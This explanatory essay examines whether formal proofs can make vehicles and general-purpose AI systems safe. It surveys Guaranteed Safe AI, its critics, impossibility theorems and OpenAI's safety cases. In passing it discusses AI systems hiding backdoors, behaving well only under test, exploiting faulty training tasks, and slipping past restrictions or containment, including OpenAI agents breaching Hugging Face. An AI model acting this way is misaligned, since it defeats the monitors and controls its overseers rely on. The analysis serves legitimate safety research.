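Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, developers must analyse the impact of any change to the computer or software platform that runs a network, because the earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over. The FAA will start with networks that stay fixed after deployment. If a network kept learning in service, nobody could say which version the evidence described. For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing updates and to check whether each update affects an approved function. If it does, they must go back to the approval authority.

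Mileage is harder than a proof to carry over to a new software version. Miles driven with the old version count for the new one only if engineers can show that the change hasn't made driving more dangerous, for example by replaying recorded situations in simulation. Even an update meant to improve safety needs its own evidence. In November 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses at least five more times after the company updated its software to prevent this.

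## Whether proofs can cover general-purpose AI systems

Simple equations describe a car's position and speed, and it has only a short list of events to avoid. A general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that answers questions, writes software and carries out tasks online, has neither advantage. Its effects depend on what people do with its output, and nobody has a complete list of the harms it could cause. The dispute about proofs for such systems is therefore much more about models and specifications than about logic.

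### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that advanced AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The paper's seventeen authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex. Their design has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
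- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

These correspond to the model, specification and proof in the wall example, but the proposal is broader. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a yes-or-no theorem. The verifier can also check each output before it takes effect, so the AI system can remain opaque, like an unverified planner behind a monitor.

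Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find, and an AI system might behave well only when it recognises a test. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders made this progress with better calculations and safety margins, not formal proofs, so the comparison supports world models more than it supports verifiers.

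The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table adds a driving example for each level.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | A planner trained only on recorded drives |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A network that generates camera images |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Learned traffic models that give enough weight to known braking formulas |
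| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | The car in front of the wall |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Stopping distances derived from the physics of tyres and brakes |
| 5 | None, because the requirement must hold in every possible world | A rule that a program never writes outside its own memory |

Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-built models, including those for self-driving cars, at level 4 or 5. That rating seems too high, because nobody derived the constant braking force in the wall example from physical laws.

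They also rank specifications, from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. The requirement p ≤ S is at level 3, which covers handwritten rules about limited properties. At level 4, the rule is a logical formula, but neural networks supply the meaning of some terms, such as "pedestrian". A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a much more comprehensive specification than p ≤ S.

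### Proofs at every stage of an attack

Tegmark and Omohundro had already made stronger claims in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They describe provable safety as the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a human expert. They also claim that formal systems can precisely model physical, digital and even social behaviour.

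Their main argument is that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. The system would have to supply a safety proof with each action it recommended, and computers would not run programs without one. In their example, terrorists try to use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA and release it from drones. The design software would output only designs proved safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof.

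The argument is mathematically sound, but a theorem rules out events only in its model, and an AI system trying to get around its restrictions could exploit any difference between that model and the world.

### What nobody can model or measure

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that no engineered product has a proof of this kind. NASA's engineers used a formal verification tool on a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out errors in the computer's design but not a short circuit, and it proved nothing about the landing itself.

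The virus example would need far more, because proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress.

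A simulation also needs a starting state, just as the wall proof needs the car's position and speed. Dickson gives the example of a map of human brain tissue that Google scientists completed in 2024. It covers one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of a brain, and takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

For a chatbot, it isn't even clear what to simulate. Its developer can't know whether a reader will post an answer online, use it in a speech or ignore it. Banning false statements wouldn't be enough to prevent misinformation, because a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

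Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They consider a different rule, that a system must never give advice it believes is harmful. To verify this, engineers would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network, which is an unsolved problem.

Dickson also doubts that outsiders could rely on the certificates. Anyone can check the mathematics of a proof about a DNA synthesis machine, but only a detailed inspection can show that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. A person using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the system at all. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't rule out proofs. Authorities that approve cars already audit manufacturers and test their vehicles, and regulators could inspect AI systems in a similar way if developers gave them access.

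### Bounds instead of exact models

Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing that a world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, which includes everything the world might do and possibly more. If the true temperature will be 37 degrees, a model that predicts only "below 50" is imprecise but correct. Starting data can be imprecise in the same way.

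Proofs about cars already rely on this idea. The wall proof needs to assume only that the brakes deliver at least b, and a perception contract needs to state only the largest possible error. Ammann is right that exact simulation isn't always necessary, but the method needs a useful bound. A limit on how fast a pedestrian can accelerate is useful because it leaves most of the road free for the car. Nobody knows a comparable limit on how people might respond to a paragraph of text. If the model allows every possible response, it will include a disastrous response to almost any answer, and the verifier will have to reject nearly every answer.

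Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against each. This would work if someone could find a set that included all real behaviour and still left the system something useful to do. Commenters on Ammann's reply were sceptical. One asked how anyone would produce such a model of human psychology, and another called the claim that useful sound approximations are feasible "risible".

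Supporters also dispute what the guarantee has to achieve. Dickson wrote that most of them expect to prove a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 proposal allows specifications with probabilities and requires only a quantified level of risk. Ammann distinguishes three kinds of result:

- A yes-or-no proof might show that two subsystems never run at the same time.
- A proved bound might show that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 °C.
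- A convergence proof shows that an estimate approaches a correct bound as the computer runs for longer. It doesn't show how wrong the present estimate might be.

The probability that the world model itself is wrong matters too. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

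(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose a system takes one step per second and ε is one in a million. The formula guarantees a 92% chance of safety over a day, but only about 7% over 30 days. ε also has to come from outside the proof, and nobody knows how to measure it for human behaviour.

Ammann therefore suggests guarantees over short periods, after which the system must either pass verification again or shut down. During each period, a monitor would compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a backup if the two diverged. Monitoring is useful even with a real guarantee, because every guarantee has assumptions, and ModelPlex's checks exist to detect when those assumptions fail. The comment that called sound approximations risible was wrong to call monitoring pointless when there is a real guarantee.

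Short certification periods suit a drone that can land if its certificate expires. They help less with a chatbot, because someone might use its instructions for making a poison months after receiving them, and a backup controller can't take the answer back.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because a system can carry out a plan by finding one route that works, without knowing every route to harm that a guarantee would have to cover. An AI system might also predict events accurately using knowledge that no person could read or audit.

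### Narrower tasks and AI-written models

Supporters have since described a more modest version of the DNA example, in which a biosafety board would list permitted sequences and the synthesis machine would make only those. Comparing a sequence with a list requires no model of the human body, so engineers could plausibly prove that the software does it correctly. Experts would still have to judge each sequence by ordinary scientific methods, and researchers would have to wait for approval of new ones. The machine would also need protection against physical tampering.

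Software is another promising domain. A program's meaning is already mathematical, so a general-purpose system could write code with a proof, and a small checker could reject any code whose proof failed. Some critics support this. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for other AI safety work. He also thinks that building only such tools, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

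Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will also help with the harder parts. Language models could write world models as short probabilistic programs, which people could read and correct. Other methods would learn many possible models from data and give each a probability, so that the guarantee reflected the remaining uncertainty. Using many models guards against overconfidence in a single wrong one, but not against all of them omitting the same danger.

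Dickson accepts that AI will speed up theorem proving, and the rapid progress in AI-written proofs since 2024 bears this out. He objects that modelling and specification are the bottleneck, and that experts have already spent decades on the necessary science.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, funds research on this approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to develop mathematical languages and tools for world models and specifications, train AI systems to use them, and test the results in applications such as electricity networks. In early 2025, one supporter of guaranteed safe AI conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet and pointed to ARIA-funded projects as tests of the idea. The supporter added that researchers had not promised significant projects for 2024, and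 that several were deliberately starting with conceptual work.

### An incompleteness theorem

Two theoretical papers claim that the obstacles are more fundamental. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) measures the information in a string of symbols x by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it.

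Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy it must follow as a single string x. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that, for any sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list, there is some threshold above which no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

has a proof.

Suppose such proofs existed for arbitrarily large n. A program could then search through all proofs until it found one, and print the x that the proof described. The program would consist of a fixed amount of code plus n itself, which takes about log n symbols to write down. For large n the program is shorter than n, so K(x) is less than n, which contradicts the proved statement.

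Hasan's theorem is essentially a classic result by Gregory Chaitin with a compliance condition added, and its proof is convincing. The theorem concerns proofs that a case is both compliant and complex, and the difficulty comes entirely from proving that it is complex. The theorem therefore doesn't support the paper's main conclusion, that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case of high complexity.

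A policy might be that a car must never brake harder than 8 m/s². Even if the input is a camera image with millions of unpredictable pixels, a verifier can prove that the case complies by comparing the braking command with 8 m/s². The proof does not require showing that the image is complex, which the verifier may be unable to do. The same is true of any policy that a program can check for a given input and output.

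Hasan's proposed remedy of attaching a proof of compliance to each output also conflicts with the conclusion, because the program that checked those proofs would itself be a fixed verifier. The paper has one author and lists no journal or conference that has reviewed it.

### Complexity barriers

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims to show in five ways that highly capable AI can't be made safe. The strongest result is about the computing time needed to decide whether a given system is safe for every input. For a class of systems that can implement any yes-or-no function of m input bits, this problem is coNP-complete, the counterpart of the result that finding a counterexample for a network is NP-complete. One unsafe input disproves safety, but there may be no short proof that all 2ᵐ inputs are safe.

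Like the reduction from 3-SAT to networks, the proof turns a logical formula into a system. The system is safe for all inputs exactly when the formula is always true. The result is plausible given what researchers already know about networks.

Yao extends the impossibility theorem to systems with a small permitted error rate, but the proof covers only rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits. A practical safety requirement of about one failure in a billion is outside this range for any system with 30 or more input bits, because 2⁻³⁰ is already slightly less than one in a billion and the limit halves with every further bit. Yao argues the reverse, that the requirement falls within the range for sufficiently complex systems. If engineers knew how often each input occurred, about 3 billion random tests without a failure would support a rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence.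 The theorem doesn't rule out such testing, though it would be expensive and wouldn't protect against an attacker who chose the inputs.

Another of the five results is that the set of safe networks has zero volume among all possible networks, so training would almost never find one. The proof contains an error, because it also assumes that the safety margin changes continuously with the weights. Under that assumption, a network with more margin than it needs stays safe when its weights change slightly, so the safe networks around it fill a region with positive volume. In the wall example, a controller that brakes ten metres early is still safe if it brakes a millimetre later.

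The paper's own experiment is also hard to reconcile with this result. In it, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%. That limit is a looser standard of safety than the theorem uses, but the experiment shows that safe policies can be rare without having zero volume. Some later results, including a lower bound on the risk of any trained system, depend on the zero-volume claim.

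Yao's paper also has a single author and lists no journal or conference that has reviewed it. According to the paper, a check of the core theorems in the proof assistant Lean is still in progress. A completed check might well have exposed the error, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

### Worst-case inputs and worst-case systems

Yao anticipates the objection that real systems are easier to verify than the worst case, and argues that a capable AI system would search for the inputs that make safeguards fail. This is a good reason to require safety for every input, as the wall theorem does, but it doesn't mean a verifier has to work for every system. The coNP result applies to a verifier that must handle any system somebody might construct, including one built around a deliberately difficult logical puzzle.

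No program can decide whether every possible piece of software is safe, but engineers can choose to build systems that can be verified. They can divide a program into small parts with contracts, limit a network to a few inputs, or reject any design that the verifier can't handle in time. Researchers have proved important properties of an operating-system kernel and a compiler because the developers wrote both with proof in mind.

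A verifier that sometimes fails to find a proof can also be used safely if the system may act only with a valid proof. When the verifier finds none, the system refuses or uses a fallback. This makes the system less useful, as false alarms do with a monitor. Yao accepts part of this argument, since one of the paper's three options is to limit what AI systems can do so that verification remains feasible. Neither theorem establishes whether a system limited in this way could compete with less restricted ones.

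### Contracts around an unproved model

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues set out a less ambitious research agenda in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026). It concerns cars, drones and robots that use foundation models, which are large networks trained for many different tasks. The researchers want to verify the contracts and interfaces around the foundation model, without trying to prove the model itself correct, in a design they call the Foundation Model Assurance Stack.

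The stack has three parts and a layer that operates while the vehicle is moving:

- **System construction.** The foundation model turns sensor data into an explicit description of objects, positions and relationships, and helps with planning, but does not control the vehicle directly.
- **Testing.** Engineers generate scenarios, look for failures and compare the system's behaviour with its specifications.
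- **Verification.** Tools check whether the components' contracts fit together and whether translations between representations preserve their meaning. Engineers also derive monitors from the properties they have verified.
- **Operation.** A monitor and a verified fallback controller guard the learned controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

The interface has to carry more than a label. If the model reports a pedestrian, it should also supply the evidence, the uncertainty, how long the report is valid and the conditions under which it is reliable. The interface contract also fixes the units and coordinate system, which would prevent mix-ups between feet and metres that can make a system fail even when its proof is correct. When an assumption fails, the component must report "unknown" instead of passing on a guess.

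Suppose the model reports a stationary pedestrian 30 metres ahead, with an error of at most 1 metre, and the report may be 0.2 seconds old when the car acts on it. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in time if

0.2v + v²/10 ≤ 29,

which allows a speed of about 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. A tool can verify this calculation and check that the planner respects the limit. It can't verify that the pedestrian really is within a metre of the reported position. Zheng and colleagues recognise this and treat contracts for learned components as statements of what engineers expect, not as guarantees in themselves.

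Foundation models may also draft the contracts if other tools check the drafts. Those tools can find conflicting requirements or mismatched types, and tests can reveal a contract that doesn't fit the system's behaviour. An omission could still remain if no test reveals it.

The agenda is a sensible extension of the methods already used for cars, but it reports no complete system built this way. It also does not address the hardest part of the problem. A vehicle has positions, speeds and a fairly short list of forbidden events, no matter how general the model inside it is. A chatbot that gives medical or political advice has no equivalent, so a contract about the format and uncertainty of its answers would not cover most of the possible harm.

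### OpenAI's safety cases

Developers of the largest AI models have begun to borrow safety cases from other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, describes the debate about how to do this as still at an early stage. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before reinforcement learning continues on its most advanced models. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

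*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, Wallstreetcn, 2026) summarises OpenAI's guidelines for AI training safety. Researchers should check training data and repair faulty tasks that a model could exploit to score well. They should isolate models in secure environments, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor for known kinds of misbehaviour. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, training should pause automatically. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must write a report arguing against it, and any senior leader who reviews it can veto the training run.

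In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It described several layers of protection, including virtual machines, networks cut off from the internet, monitoring, and having OpenAI's strongest models attack the containment. None of these measures is a formal proof. The document also concluded that isolation alone is not enough, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

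Proofs could still support parts of such a safety case. A verified kernel could help keep a model's program out of the monitor's memory. Metric temporal logic can easily express the rule that training must be paused whenever an alert has gone unacknowledged for a set number of minutes. Engineers could prove that the control software obeys this rule whatever the model does, as long as the model can't alter the software. They couldn't prove in the same way that the monitor will raise an alert whenever a model misbehaves, because that would require a formal definition of misbehaviour.
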